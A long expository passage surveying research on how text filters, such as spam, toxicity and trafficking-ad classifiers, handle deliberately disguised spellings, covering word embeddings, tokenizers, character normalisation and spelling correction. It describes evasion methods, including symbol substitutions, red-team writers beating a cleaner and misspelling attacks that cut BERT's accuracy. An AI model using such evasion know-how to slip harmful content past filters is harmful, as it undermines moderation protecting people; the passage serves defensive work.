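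They ran an *ablation*, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time and repeating the test to see which parts mattered. When they started the network with random word vectors instead of the skip-gram ones, weighted accuracy fell from 0.772 to 0.757. In a sample of 100 suspected and 100 unsuspected ads, that would be three more mistakes. The drop is several times the standard errors they report (0.004 and 0.003), so it is probably real. But removing batch normalisation, a routine way to stabilise neural network training, lowered the score slightly more, to 0.754.

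Wang and colleagues' settings allowed the network to adjust its word vectors while it learned from the labelled ads, so the vectors that started out random were probably trained too. The ablation therefore measures what the 168,000 unlabelled ads added to the labelled ones, which is what someone deciding whether to collect such text would want to know.

One of the simpler models compared with the neural network used no word vectors. It used weighted word counts and a form of logistic regression designed for ordered ratings, and its weighted accuracy was 0.781, slightly above the network's 0.772. The network had higher ordinary accuracy (0.818 against 0.801), and its predicted ratings were closer to the specialists' on average.

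This is less damaging to the defence than it looks. If "@a$h" occurs often enough in the labelled ads, a classifier that counts words can learn directly that it is suspicious. Context-based vectors should help most with a spelling that is common in the unlabelled text but rare or absent in the labelled ads, because the classifier can then apply what it learned about "cash". Wang and colleagues split one collection of ads at random into training and test sets, so many of the disguised spellings in the test ads had probably also occurred in the training ads. They did not report separate results for spellings that were absent from the training ads.

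Neither group measured accuracy under attack. They could have disguised the most informative words in the test ads and classified the ads again, as Gong and colleagues did with spam. The ads already contain real disguises, but without comparing disguised and plain versions, we can't tell from the overall scores how much harm the disguises did or how much the vectors prevented.

### Which text, and how much of it

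Later work supports training on the adversary's own kind of text. In *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis*, Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on escort ads collected between 2020 and 2025. Their models were better than well-known general models at deciding whether two ads had the same author, even when the general models had been trained further on the same ads. General models without this extra training did worse than word counts alone.

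The training text also needs enough examples from the people who deliberately misspell words. *The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026), a study of recruitment through online job boards, found that word embeddings and language models behaved differently on safe and risky job ads. A large collection with very few risky ads might therefore produce poor vectors for deliberate misspellings, even if its vectors for ordinary words are good.

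Wang and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they increased their training text from about 70,000 ads to about 170,000, and concluded that they had enough. That may be true for predicting ratings on typical ads, but it may not have been enough for disguised spellings, most of which are too rare to affect an average score much.

Whether a disguise gets a vector depends on both the amount of text and the minimum count. Suppose a disguise appears in one ad out of every 50,000. A million ads would contain about 20 examples, and 168,000 ads would contain about three. With a minimum count of five, the disguise would get a vector from the larger collection but not from the smaller one. Lowering the minimum to two would give it a vector from the smaller collection, but that vector would depend on about three examples. Going through the text 50 times, as Wang and colleagues did, moves a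 rare word's vector further from its random starting point, but the word still has the same few neighbours on every pass.

Reposted ads can raise a disguised spelling's count without adding new contexts. Freeman and colleagues' database had more than 240 million ads but only 19.8 million distinct texts, so each text appeared about 12 times on average. If somebody posts the same ad five times and it contains "@a$h" once, the spelling reaches a minimum count of five with only one set of neighbouring words. Freeman and colleagues trained on the distinct texts, but neither of the two earlier papers describes removing repeated ads. A builder should remove them before applying the minimum count and also look for near-copies, since changing only the price or the name leaves the context almost the same.

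### How wide a window

A narrow window suits disguised spellings, as the "Hogwarts" example suggested, but it leaves fewer neighbouring words from which to learn a rare spelling's vector. Five occurrences of a spelling give at most 20 word-context pairs with a window of two words on each side, and at most 50 with five words on each side, as in Wang and colleagues' system.

Escort ads make the window size harder to choose because they often consist of loose lists of words with little grammar. Tong and colleagues chose skip-gram partly because it does not rely on word order. In such a list, the word next to "cash" may be little more informative about its meaning than a word four places away, so a narrow window may have less of its usual advantage. Tong and colleagues do not give their window size, and Wang and colleagues report results for only one. Shahrokh Esfahani and colleagues used a window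 of three words with fastText but did not publish a comparison of widths. A builder would therefore have to train vectors with several window sizes and check which places known disguised spellings closest to the original words.

### What happens to the symbols

Removing punctuation before training can defeat the method. Wang and colleagues stripped punctuation, phone numbers and line breaks from their ads and converted the text to lower case. Their cleaned examples include "look who s back", so they seem to have replaced at least some punctuation with spaces. If they did the same with "@" and "$", "@a$h" became "a" and "h", and skip-gram was never trained on it as a word.

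Freeman and colleagues published the tokenizer code for one of their word-counting models. It deletes punctuation without leaving a space, which turns "@a$h" into "ah". The table compares these two treatments with splitting the text only at spaces.

| Spelling in the ad | Split only at spaces | Symbols become spaces | Symbols deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| @a$h | @a$h | a, h | ah |
| c@sh | c@sh | c, sh | csh |
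| d0ll@r | d0ll@r | d0ll, r | d0llr |
| l.i.k.e | l.i.k.e | l, i, k, e | like |
| cash! | cash! | cash | cash |
| sha re | sha, re | sha, re | sha, re |

Turning symbols into spaces is the worst of the three for disguised spellings, because it breaks up most of them. Deleting symbols restores "l.i.k.e" to "like" and leaves "csh" as a single form that can have its own vector. But it also turns "@a$h" into "ah", which is already a word, so the disguised spelling would share a vector with the exclamation.

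Splitting text only at spaces keeps disguised words whole if they contain no spaces, but it also gives "cash", "cash!" and "cash," separate vectors, so each vector is trained on fewer examples. A reasonable compromise is to remove commas, full stops and exclamation marks from the ends of words, but keep all symbols inside words and keep "@" and "$" wherever they occur. This turns "cash!" into "cash" and leaves "@a$h" intact. None of these rules rejoins a word that has been split by a space, such as "sha re".

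Tong and colleagues don't describe their tokenizer, but a diagram of their system shows "d0ll@r" entering as one word, which suggests that the tokenizer kept symbols inside words. Wang and colleagues' system could still learn from disguised words spelled only with letters. They point out "toght", a possibly deliberate misspelling of "tight", in one of the ads their classifier rated most suspicious.

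Shahrokh Esfahani and colleagues found no significant difference when they removed emojis and punctuation. For averaged fastText vectors, average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks suspicious ads above others, was 0.81 before removal and 0.80 after. This is useful evidence about ordinary ads, but weaker evidence about a determined adversary, who would put symbols into the words that the classifier relies on.

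Cleaning can also remove evidence of disguise. In *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, Lugo-Graulich and Meyer (2021) compared ads from closed trafficking cases with ads from other cases. Ads with a phone number disguised by emojis, spelled-out digits or extra spaces were almost 12 times as likely to be linked to trafficking, after allowing for other indicators. They did not find this in massage ads. The National Institute of Justice, summarising the same research in *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), puts the sample at just over 1,600 ads and says that the results need replication. Still, a builder who wants to delete phone numbers could first record whether each one was disguised and give the classifier that information as a separate input.

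### Using the vectors to find new code words

Wang and colleagues also used their vectors to look for coded terms that investigators did not yet know. They had put spaces around every emoji before training, so each emoji counted as a word and could have its own vector. They then mapped the most frequent of the 968 emojis in their ads using t-SNE, a method that plots long vectors in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible.

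On the map, smileys appeared near other smileys, and flowers near flowers. Skip-gram was not given the pictures, so these groups came only from the words and emojis around each emoji. A non-profit organisation had given Wang and colleagues a list of emojis that investigators treated as warning signs. On that list, the cherry and the lollipop stood for an underage victim. Grapes, a strawberry, candy, ice cream and a pair of dolls were next to them on the map, and Wang and colleagues suggested that investigators consider adding these to the list.

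They say the same approach works for acronyms and deliberate typos, though they show results only for emojis. Errors matter less here than in automatic classification, because an analyst looking for new code words can make use of synonyms as well as respellings and can reject harmless neighbours. The analyst should check the cosine similarity of the original vectors, since a flat map cannot preserve all the distances between vectors of 128 numbers. New terms appear only after somebody retrains the vectors on recent ads.

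Freeman and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer ads, with vectors from their own language model. Among the 50 nearest neighbours of the crown emoji, which law enforcement sources associate with commercial sex, they found several other emojis from published warning lists and some that were not on those lists. They took this as a sign that the coded vocabulary had changed or was larger than people had thought.

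But similar use does not establish what an emoji means. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer found that emojis did not help to predict which ads came from trafficking cases, and sex workers who had not been trafficked told them that emojis were simply a marketing tool. The cherry and strawberry emojis may be close together on the map because both are cheerful decorations. Adding the strawberry to a warning list because it is close to the cherry could send investigators after people who have nothing to do with trafficking.

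## Testing whether disguises land near their originals

Neither of the two groups that trained vectors on escort ads reported whether "@a$h" was near "cash". Checking this requires only a list of known disguised words with their originals and the cosine similarity of each pair.

Nguyen and Grieve (2020) ran the most thorough direct test in *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?* They found that common misspellings get vectors close to those of the original words, while deliberate respellings end up much further away. They studied how people use spelling on social media, not evasion, which limits how far their results apply to building a defence.

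### Seven types of respelling

They trained separate skip-gram vectors on 14.1 million tweets posted in the London area over a year and on 269 million comments from popular Reddit forums over six months. They then searched both collections for pairs of spellings, checked the candidates by hand and kept 794 pairs. Both spellings had to occur at least 20 times in each collection.

The cosine similarities in the table are for vectors of 300 numbers and are averages over the two collections. The last two columns give the share of respellings whose nearest neighbour was the original word.

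| Type | Example | Pairs | Cosine similarity | Original nearest, Reddit | Original nearest, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American | flavour, flavor | 57 | 0.72 | 94% | 53% |
| Common misspellings | existance | 76 | 0.71 | 57% | 63% |
| Swapped letters | myslef | 85 | 0.66 | 52% | 30% |
| Neighbouring key | intetesting | 40 | 0.56 | 13% | 14% |
| Dropped g | goin | 233 | 0.48 | 10% | 8% |
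| Omitted vowels | grl | 45 | 0.48 | 8% | 20% |
| Lengthening | andddddd | 258 | 0.46 | 2% | 1% |

Random pairs of words averaged 0.12, so all seven types did far better than chance. This supports the claim that skip-gram can relate two spellings without using their letters. But the vectors were often far from identical. Pairs like "goin" and "going", which are the same word, averaged only 0.48. Nguyen and Grieve found higher averages for pairs of different grammatical forms, with 0.61 for verbs and their "-ing" forms, like "ask" and "asking", and 0.64 for singular and plural nouns.

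Nguyen and Grieve found that the original word was almost never the nearest neighbour of a lengthened one. Many of the nearest neighbours were other lengthened words.

A classifier can still benefit from a vector that is only moderately close to the original word's. In the earlier spam example, "cash" multiplied the odds of spam by 10, and losing the word turned odds of 4 to 1 for spam into 5 to 2 against. Suppose that a classifier gives a disguised spelling a share of the original word's evidence equal to the cosine similarity of their vectors. This is a simplification, because real classifiers also respond to the part of the vector that points elsewhere. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so a similarity of 0.48 would multiply the odds by 10^0.48, or about 3, which would bring the disguised message to 1.2 to 1 for spam. A similarity of 0.71 would bring it to 2 to 1.

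### What else the vectors contain

Nguyen and Grieve also tested whether each type of respelling shifts a word's vector in a consistent direction. If dropping the g always has the same effect, the difference between "cookin" and "cooking" should be about the same as the difference between "movin" and "moving", so that

movin − cookin + cooking ≈ moving

The program computes the left-hand side and looks for the word whose vector is closest to the result. This kind of analogy test can be misleading, because if "cookin" and "cooking" are close together, subtracting one and adding the other changes little, and the program returns the nearest neighbour of "movin". As a control, Nguyen and Grieve recorded how often that neighbour was already the right answer (the last two columns of the table).

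On Reddit, the arithmetic raised the success rate from 10% to 38% for dropped g's, from 13% to 63% for neighbouring keys and from 57% to 88% for common misspellings. For lengthening, the rate rose only from 2% to 8%. On Twitter, which had about a nineteenth as many posts, the arithmetic improved results for three types of misspelling, worsened them for three and left one unchanged.

A builder could try the same correction on disguised spellings. For example, they could take many known pairs in which "@" replaces "a", subtract the original word's vector from the disguised word's vector in each pair, and average the differences. They could then subtract that average from the vector of a new disguise. The Twitter results suggest that this would need a lot of training text.

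For their third test, Nguyen and Grieve trained a simple classifier to identify the type of respelling from the difference between the two vectors in a pair. Choosing "lengthening" every time would be right for 32% of the pairs. A classifier can also do well by recognising the original word, since only words ending in "-ing" can lose their g. Given only the original word's vector, the classifier was right for 66% of the Reddit pairs, and adding the respelling's frequency raised this to 72%. Using the difference between the vectors raised it to 87%. On Twitter, the difference was almost no better than the original word's vector and the respelling's frequency together (73% against 72%).

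So with enough text, skip-gram vectors contain information about the style of writing as well as the meaning of the word. This helps explain why the two spellings don't get the same vector. A filter might even learn to treat the difference between the vectors as suspicious.

Nguyen and Grieve repeated their tests with fastText, which uses a word's letters as well as its context. The largest difference was for dropped g's, where the average similarity was 0.72 with fastText and 0.48 with skip-gram. On Twitter, fastText made the original word the nearest neighbour for 77% of these spellings, against 8% for skip-gram. But fastText was no better at swapped letters (0.64 against 0.66) or omitted vowels (0.46 against 0.48). They did not tune either method, so these small differences are weak evidence. They suspect that fastText places "goin" artificially close to "going", because people use the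 two in different social settings. That matters to a linguist, but much less for a filter that only uses the word's meaning.

### Why deliberate respellings end up further away

Similarities were lowest for dropped g's, omitted vowels and lengthening, which are usually deliberate. Common misspellings and swapped letters are mostly accidents. Nguyen and Grieve suggest that people use deliberate respellings in more specific contexts. A person may write "goin" to a friend and "going" to an employer, while someone who can't spell "existence" will probably get it wrong everywhere.

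Their data fit this explanation. They used a program to estimate Twitter users' ages from profile information such as names and pictures. It estimated that 67% of the sampled users who lengthened words were under 30, compared with 37% of those who used the plain forms. On Reddit, users dropped the g from 3.8% of "-ing" words in a forum for teenagers and from 0.05% in one for legal advice.

Neighbouring-key typos don't fit the pattern neatly. They are surely accidents, but their average similarity to the originals was only 0.56. They are rarer than dropped g's, which may have given them poorer vectors. Nguyen and Grieve found that the type of respelling still mattered after they allowed for frequency, but their model explained only 37% of the variation in similarity. Dropped g's also occur mostly in verbs, and lengthening mostly in interjections and conversational words, so part of the gap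 may come from the words rather than the writers' intentions.

The result probably does not carry over to evasion, because the deliberate respellings in this test were stylistic. "Noooothing" has an emphasis that "nothing" lacks, whereas a spammer who writes "c@sh" wants people to read "cash" and would write that if the filter allowed it. The words around "c@sh" should therefore be the same ones that spammers put around "cash". None of the seven types replaced letters with symbols, so the test also provides no direct evidence about "c@sh" or "@a$h".

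Evasive spellings can become a style. In 2012 Instagram banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and the community that used them began to respell them. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) followed 672 respellings of 17 hashtags through 2.4 million posts in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*. The spellings moved further from the originals over time, newcomers adopted the most extreme ones, and posts with more extreme spellings got more likes.

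Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts under the respelled tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community did. If a disguise comes to mark membership of a group in this way, its vector may behave more like that of "goin" than that of "existance".

### Slang and unstandardised spelling

Tests on slang have produced worse results. UrbanDictionary, an online slang dictionary written by its users, describes many words as other spellings of ordinary ones. Saphra and Lopez (2016), in *Evaluating Informal-Domain Word Representations With UrbanDictionary*, collected 620 such pairs and tested them on GloVe vectors trained on 121 gigabytes of English tweets. They ranked the words of a formal vocabulary by cosine similarity to each slang spelling. The original word came first for 11% of the pairs and in the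 top 20 for 24%.

Some of those failures were due to problems with the list. UrbanDictionary gives "tarp" as a spelling of "trap", but the nearest formal word to "tarp" was "tarpaulin", which is what most people mean by it. Other failures were real, such as "orgasim", which was closer to "abscess" and "hysterectomy" than to "orgasm", so its vector reflected a medical topic but not the word.

Chai, Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *How to Evaluate Word Representations of Informal Domain?*, reran the test with skip-gram on a much smaller collection of tweets, 2.35 gigabytes. The setting that put the most originals in the top 20 did so for 41 of 248 pairs (17%), with 10 of them in first place. This experiment also provides some of the missing evidence on window size. With vectors of 200 numbers, widening the window from 5 words to 10 and then 15 cut the number of originals in the top 20 from 41 to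 31 and then 29. With 100 numbers, it fell from 32 to 23 and then 18. A narrow window seems to suit respellings, although the experiment didn't test any below five words.

Results from old Yiddish books are more encouraging. Most of these books predate the standard spelling proposed in 1936, so the same word appears in several spellings. Kulick, Ryant and colleagues (2022), in *A Part-of-Speech Tagger for Yiddish*, trained GloVe vectors on about 650 million words of scanned books and published the two nearest neighbours of four words. For three of the four, both neighbours were other spellings of the same word. The vectors matched a spelling of "badaytung" ("meaning") that occurred only 141 times.

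The fourth word was "bur", which means a boor. Its nearest neighbours were "bud" (a shop) and "bukh" (a book), probably because the scanning software often misread the last letter of "bukh". The examples of "bur" and "bud" that Kulick and colleagues checked were such errors. This is the "lime" problem with the proportions reversed, since misreadings of "bukh" seem to have outnumbered genuine uses of "bur" and moved its vector towards "book". A disguise that is already a word can therefore get a useful vector if the disguised use is more common in the training text.

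Four hand-picked words can show that the effect exists, but not how often it occurs.

### A test procedure

A builder first needs a list of disguised spellings and their original words, taken from the kind of messages the filter will screen. Finding the disguises among the nearest neighbours of "cash" would make the test circular, because the list would include only the ones the vectors already handle well. Saphra and Lopez chose UrbanDictionary to avoid this problem. Moderators' reports or messages read by hand would also avoid it.

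Another method is to search by spelling. Sarker and Gonzalez-Hernandez (2018), in *An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources*, listed every word within a few edits of 20 drug names and labelled the results by hand, which gave 574 misspellings. Their limit was six edits, or two fewer than the number of letters in the name if that was smaller. For "cash" the limit would be two edits, which would find "@a$h" but not "¢@$#". The list of disguises should therefore combine methods and record the type of each disguise, so that an average doesn't hide failures on one type.

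The next figure to report is coverage, the number of disguised forms on the list that have a vector. Researchers mostly removed the missing forms before testing. Nguyen and Grieve required 20 occurrences, and Sarker and Gonzalez-Hernandez dropped every misspelling that had no vector. Chai and colleagues started with about 25,000 pairs, but a minimum count of 200 and a formal vocabulary list left them with 248, so their 17% applies only to those 248. A builder should run the raw messages through the real tokenizer and count every missing disguise as a failure.

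For each disguise that has a vector, the builder can rank ordinary words by their similarity to it and note the original's position. It is better to leave other respellings out of the ranking, as Saphra and Lopez did, because "ca$h" and "c4sh" could push "cash" down the list for "c@sh", even though having them nearby does no harm.

A similarity score means little without a baseline. Sarker and Gonzalez-Hernandez looked up the sedative Klonopin in vectors trained on social media posts about medication. The misspelling "klonipin" had a similarity of 0.90, well above the 0.71 that Nguyen and Grieve found for common misspellings, but two other drugs, Ativan (0.94) and Xanax (0.92), were closer. Even the twentieth neighbour, Lexapro, scored 0.83, and it is an antidepressant, so a score that high in those vectors did not indicate the same kind of drug.

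The test needs to compare each disguise with related words as well as random ones, especially related words that the filter must allow. If "1diot" is closer to "athlete" than to "idiot", a high similarity to "idiot" won't help much.

Random pairs should match the disguise-original pairs in word frequency, because frequency alone can affect similarity. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which destroys every real context, and trained vectors on the result. Frequent words were still more similar to one another than rare words were. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes a related problem, which is that some words are highly similar to many others. If "cash" is one of these, it will rank high for "c@sh" and for many other words, so it helps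 to check its rank for unrelated disguises too.

Frequency is also a reason to report results separately for disguises seen, say, 5 to 20 times, 20 to 100 times and more often. Wendlandt (2018) found in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* that even words that occur 100 to 200 times often have unstable nearest neighbours, so training several times is a precaution for these words as well as for the rarest disguises.

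An experiment by Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, suggests a way to find out why a rare disguise does badly. They replaced each occurrence of a word with one of several invented words, chosen at random, so that the invented words had the same contexts but different frequencies. The vectors still pointed in somewhat different directions, and the difference grew with the gap in frequency. (They used CBOW, a relative of skip-gram that predicts a word from its context.)

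A builder can do the same with "cash". If "c@sh" occurs 20 times, the builder can replace 20 random occurrences of "cash" with an invented word, retrain, and measure the similarity between the invented word and "cash". This estimates the best result that 20 examples can give. If the invented word reaches 0.55 and "c@sh" reaches 0.50, more text should help. If the invented word reaches 0.80 and "c@sh" still reaches only 0.50, people are using "c@sh" differently from "cash", and more text of the same kind won't eliminate the difference in scores.

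Good results on these tests don't guarantee a better filter. Chai and colleagues compared 24 sets of vectors on their spelling test and on a practical task, predicting the hashtags of tweets. The share of originals ranked first had a correlation of −0.5 with accuracy on held-out tweets, so vectors that did better on the spelling test tended to do worse on the practical task. Chai and colleagues concluded that the two scores rose together, but they relied on a positive correlation with the loss, and a higher loss is a worse result. Much of the negative correlation with accuracy comes from the CBOW vectors, which were the best at ranking originals first and generally the worst at predicting hashtags. The practical differences were small, with all 24 accuracies between 93% and 95%, but the spelling test clearly couldn't be used to choose the best vectors for predicting hashtags.

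The last step is therefore to run the whole filter on three versions of the same forbidden messages: the plain text, the text with its most informative words disguised, and the text with those words deleted. The share of the damage that the vectors repair is

share recovered = (caught when disguised − caught when deleted) / (caught when plain − caught when deleted)

If the filter catches 90% of the plain messages, 75% of the disguised ones and 60% of those with the words deleted, the vectors preserve half of the detection that deleting the words would lose. The disguises should occur in the unlabelled text used to train the vectors but not in the labelled messages used to train the classifier, which could otherwise learn them directly. The builder should also run the filter on harmless messages, including ones with slang and ordinary typos, because a filter that treats odd spelling as suspicious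 could catch most of the forbidden messages and still block many innocent people.

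## Cleaning and correcting the text before it is embedded

*Normalisation* rewrites disguised or misspelled words in ordinary spelling before classification. For example, it turns "c@sh" back into "cash", so the filter does not need a vector for "c@sh". Its main advantage over context-based vectors is that it can undo a disguise the first time somebody uses it, whereas skip-gram needs many examples. The main risk is that the program picks the wrong word or changes a word that nobody had disguised.

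### Fixed rules for characters

Bhalerao and colleagues use two fixed rules. The first joins single letters separated by spaces, so "l i k e" becomes "like", and then deletes any symbol that appears as every second character of a word, as in "l.i.k.e". The second replaces look-alike characters with plain letters. It uses a public list from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and a list of 38 combinations such as "/\" for "A".

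These rules are meant for five of the ten disguises in Bhalerao and colleagues' list, including those that put a space, a dot or an invisible character between all the letters of a word. Skip-gram is weakest on these disguises because the tokenizer may split the disguised words. The rules don't handle every case. If somebody writes "f r e e c a s h" with equal spaces throughout, the first rule produces "freecash" instead of "free cash".

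Symbols are harder to correct than accented letters because one symbol can stand for several letters. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting abuse in game chat that replaces "3" with "e", "4" with "a", and both "5" and "$" with "s". If such a list also replaces "@" with "a", it turns "c@sh" into "cash" but turns "@a$h", where "@" stands for "c", into "aash". It also turns the price "$5" into "ss" unless the program leaves numbers alone.

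A longer list of look-alike characters can do more harm to ordinary text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared a list of 47 characters with Unicode's full list of 1,861, using each to clean text for nine programs that detect AI-written text. In the first dataset, the full list altered 15.3% of the undisguised documents and the short one altered 2.8%. The full list also raised the false-alarm rate of four of the nine detectors, while the short list did so for none.

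However, the short list had been chosen to match the substitutions in that dataset. In a second dataset, it reversed only 61.8% of the substituted characters, while the full list reversed 98.0%. An adversary who knows the short list can use look-alikes that are not on it.

### How well the rules work

The Polish safety classifier in *Baszta* has a cleaner that converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes to Latin letters, rejoins spaced-out letters, shortens runs of a repeated letter, and turns digits and symbols back into letters, but leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses unchanged. The table gives the classifier's average score for each kind of disguise. Its average score on the plain text is 0.496.

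| Disguise | Without the cleaner | With the cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Polish accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 |

On average, the cleaner recovered about three quarters of the loss and reduced the share of changed decisions from 8.7% to 3.0%. It recovered only about half of the loss from the heavy combination. It does not restore missing accents, which had done little damage.

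The developers call this measurement "a partly closed loop". The cleaner reverses changes that the developers made themselves, and they also used three of the six disguises to train the classifier. The test prompts include almost no harmless text, so the results can't show how often the cleaner would make a harmless message look harmful.

In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022) tested a rule-based cleaner against people trying to get past it. They first tested it on artificially disguised text, using five hate-speech classifiers. Invisible characters lowered the classifiers' average score from 74% to 47%, and the cleaner restored it to 74%. But replacing letters with similar symbols, as in "@ugmented", lowered the score to 54%, and the cleaner didn't improve it because it had no rule for those replacements.

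They then asked security specialists to write hateful messages that would escape detection. In the first half of the session the specialists relied on tricks they had seen online, and in the second half they could read the cleaner's code. On the 98 messages they wrote, cleaning raised the average score only from 39.5% to 41.3%. Many of the messages used typos and symbols that the cleaner did not cover. Bitton and colleagues point out that a developer can add a rule much faster than retrain a classifier, but an adversary can also change a spelling quickly.

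Character rules can't correct coded language written in ordinary letters, because there is no original spelling to restore. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse in communities around otome games, found that nearly 40% of the toxic passages on the Chinese platform Weibo used some form of evasion. Community slang and memes appeared in 26.5% of the toxic passages, and substitutions that sound or look like the original in only 5.0%. Skip-gram can in principle learn such slang from its context.

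### Choosing a correction from the neighbouring words

Misspellings such as "stupd" don't follow a fixed substitution, so a corrector has to choose among dictionary words. One simple method picks the most common word within two edits, ignoring the rest of the sentence. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this method restored 67% of corrupted words.

Gong and colleagues also use the surrounding sentence to correct a word. When a word is not in the dictionary, their program lists the dictionary words at the smallest edit distance from it. For "stupd" these include "stupid", which adds an "i", and "stud", which drops the "p". The program then measures how well each candidate fits the vectors of the neighbouring words.

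For a window of p words on each side, let v₁, v₂ and so on be the vectors of the neighbours, and let c be the candidate's vector. The distance is

dₚ(c) = the smallest possible value of |a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … − c|² / |c|

where the program can choose any numbers for a₁, a₂ and so on. All the points that such sums can reach form the *span* of the neighbours' vectors. The span of one vector is a line, and the span of two vectors that point in different directions is a plane. The program repeats the measurement for windows of one to four words and gives the narrow windows more weight:

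total distance = d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3 + d₄/4

The candidate with the smallest total replaces the misspelling.

In an example with invented vectors, the message is "stupd stubborn horse". The vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "stubborn", (0, 1, 0) for "horse", (0.8, 0, 0.6) for "stupid" and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for "stud". "Stud" is close to "horse" because a stud is a horse kept for breeding.

With a window of one word, the only neighbour is "stubborn". The nearest point to "stupid" on its line is (0.8, 0, 0), which leaves a gap of 0.6 and a squared distance of 0.36. "Stud" has nothing in common with "stubborn", so its squared distance is 1. With a window of two words, the span also includes "horse", and both candidates are at a squared distance of 0.36. Using just these two windows, the totals are

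stupid: 0.36 + 0.36/2 = 0.54

stud: 1 + 0.36/2 = 1.18

The program picks "stupid". The wider window alone would have produced a tie, so the extra weight on the nearest neighbour decided the result.

One weakness of this measure is that it counts a candidate as a perfect fit even when its vector points directly away from a neighbour's (a cosine similarity of −1), because the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on can be negative.

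Gong and colleagues trained the vectors on Wikipedia using CBOW rather than skip-gram, then adjusted them on text of the kind they wanted to correct. Only the neighbouring words and the candidate corrections need vectors, so the program can correct a misspelling that never appears in the training text. It has less context to use when the neighbouring words are disguised too, as in "m@ke c@sh f@st".

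### How often the corrections were right

Gong and colleagues' program restored artificially misspelled words with an accuracy of 0.840 in toxic comments and 0.786 in spam. The next best tool, Ekphrasis, which corrects social media text, reached 0.713 and 0.639. One spam email contained "grfat", which is one edit from both "great" and "graft". Gong and colleagues' program changed it to "great", while the general spell checker PyEnchant changed it to "graft". The program also brought the toxicity scores and the spam filter's accuracy closer to their original values than the other tools did.

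The misspellings suited the method because none was more than two edits from the original. Heavier disguises can make the list of candidates useless. "¢@$#" contains no letters, so every word of up to four letters is exactly four edits away, and the list would include "the" and "a" as well as "cash". The list can also omit the right word. "Moni" is two edits from "money" but only one from "mini", so "money" would not be a candidate, however well it fitted the sentence.

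The gain was smaller on real misspellings. Gong and colleagues corrected 571 tweets and ran them through a classifier that labelled each one racist, sexist or neither. The average F1 score rose from 0.727 to 0.737. The F1 score for racist tweets rose from 0.623 to 0.660, but the score for sexist tweets fell from 0.701 to 0.692. The share of racist tweets caught rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. Those percentages would fit a sample with as few as 47 racist tweets, in which the classifier caught three more after correction.

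Some of the harm to the sexist class came from abbreviations. The program changed "kys", short for "kill yourself", to "keys", and the classifier then got that tweet wrong. Gong and colleagues had added common slang from the training tweets to the dictionary to prevent such errors, but the program still treated rarer slang as misspellings.

### Predicting the intended word

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) replaced the dictionary search with a neural network that processes the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, but not their order, so "sahre" and "share" are the same input. They trained the network to restore film reviews in which they had dropped, added, swapped or replaced letters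 inside words.

Their adversary was much harsher than random typing errors because it tried every allowed edit until one changed the classifier's decision. They tested it on BERT, a language model from Google that they had trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A single edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and training BERT on such attacks raised this only to 47.0%.

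The network's vocabulary was limited to 10,000 words, so Pruthi and colleagues also compared three ways of handling words outside it.

| Treatment of unrecognised words | Words predicted wrongly | BERT, no attack | BERT, one edit | BERT, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word recognition | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Leave the word as it is | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Try a second network that knows 78,000 words | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
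| Replace the word with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The option that got the fewest words wrong was not the best defence. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to what they call *sensitivity*, the number of different outputs an adversary can produce by varying a misspelling. Each new output gives the adversary another chance to fool the classifier, and replacing every unrecognised word with "a" removes most of those chances.

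That choice would be risky in a spam filter, however. If the network doesn't recognise "c@sh", the message "free c@sh now" becomes "free a now", and the filter loses the evidence the spammer wanted to hide. In a film review the other words usually show whether the writer liked the film, but a spam message may have only a few incriminating words.

The cleaning also damaged some ordinary text. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, replacing unrecognised words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on unattacked text from 89% to 84%, because the network changed correctly spelled names.

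A language model can also rewrite the whole message. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* includes two such tasks, but neither quite suits a filter. One restores disguised sentences that are harmless, and the other restores toxic sentences but also removes the toxicity that the filter would need to detect.

### Giving words with shared typos one code

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, group dictionary words that could produce the same typo and give each group one code, rather than choosing a single correction. The classifier receives only the codes, so if a word and all its likely typos share a code, swapping one for another doesn't change the classifier's output.

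The drawback is that the classifier can no longer tell some words apart. "Cach" is one edit from "cash", "catch" and "coach", so the safest grouping puts all three together. Jones and colleagues also tried a second grouping, which splits some of these groups to keep common words distinct. A typo that could belong to several groups then gets the code of the most common word it could have come from.

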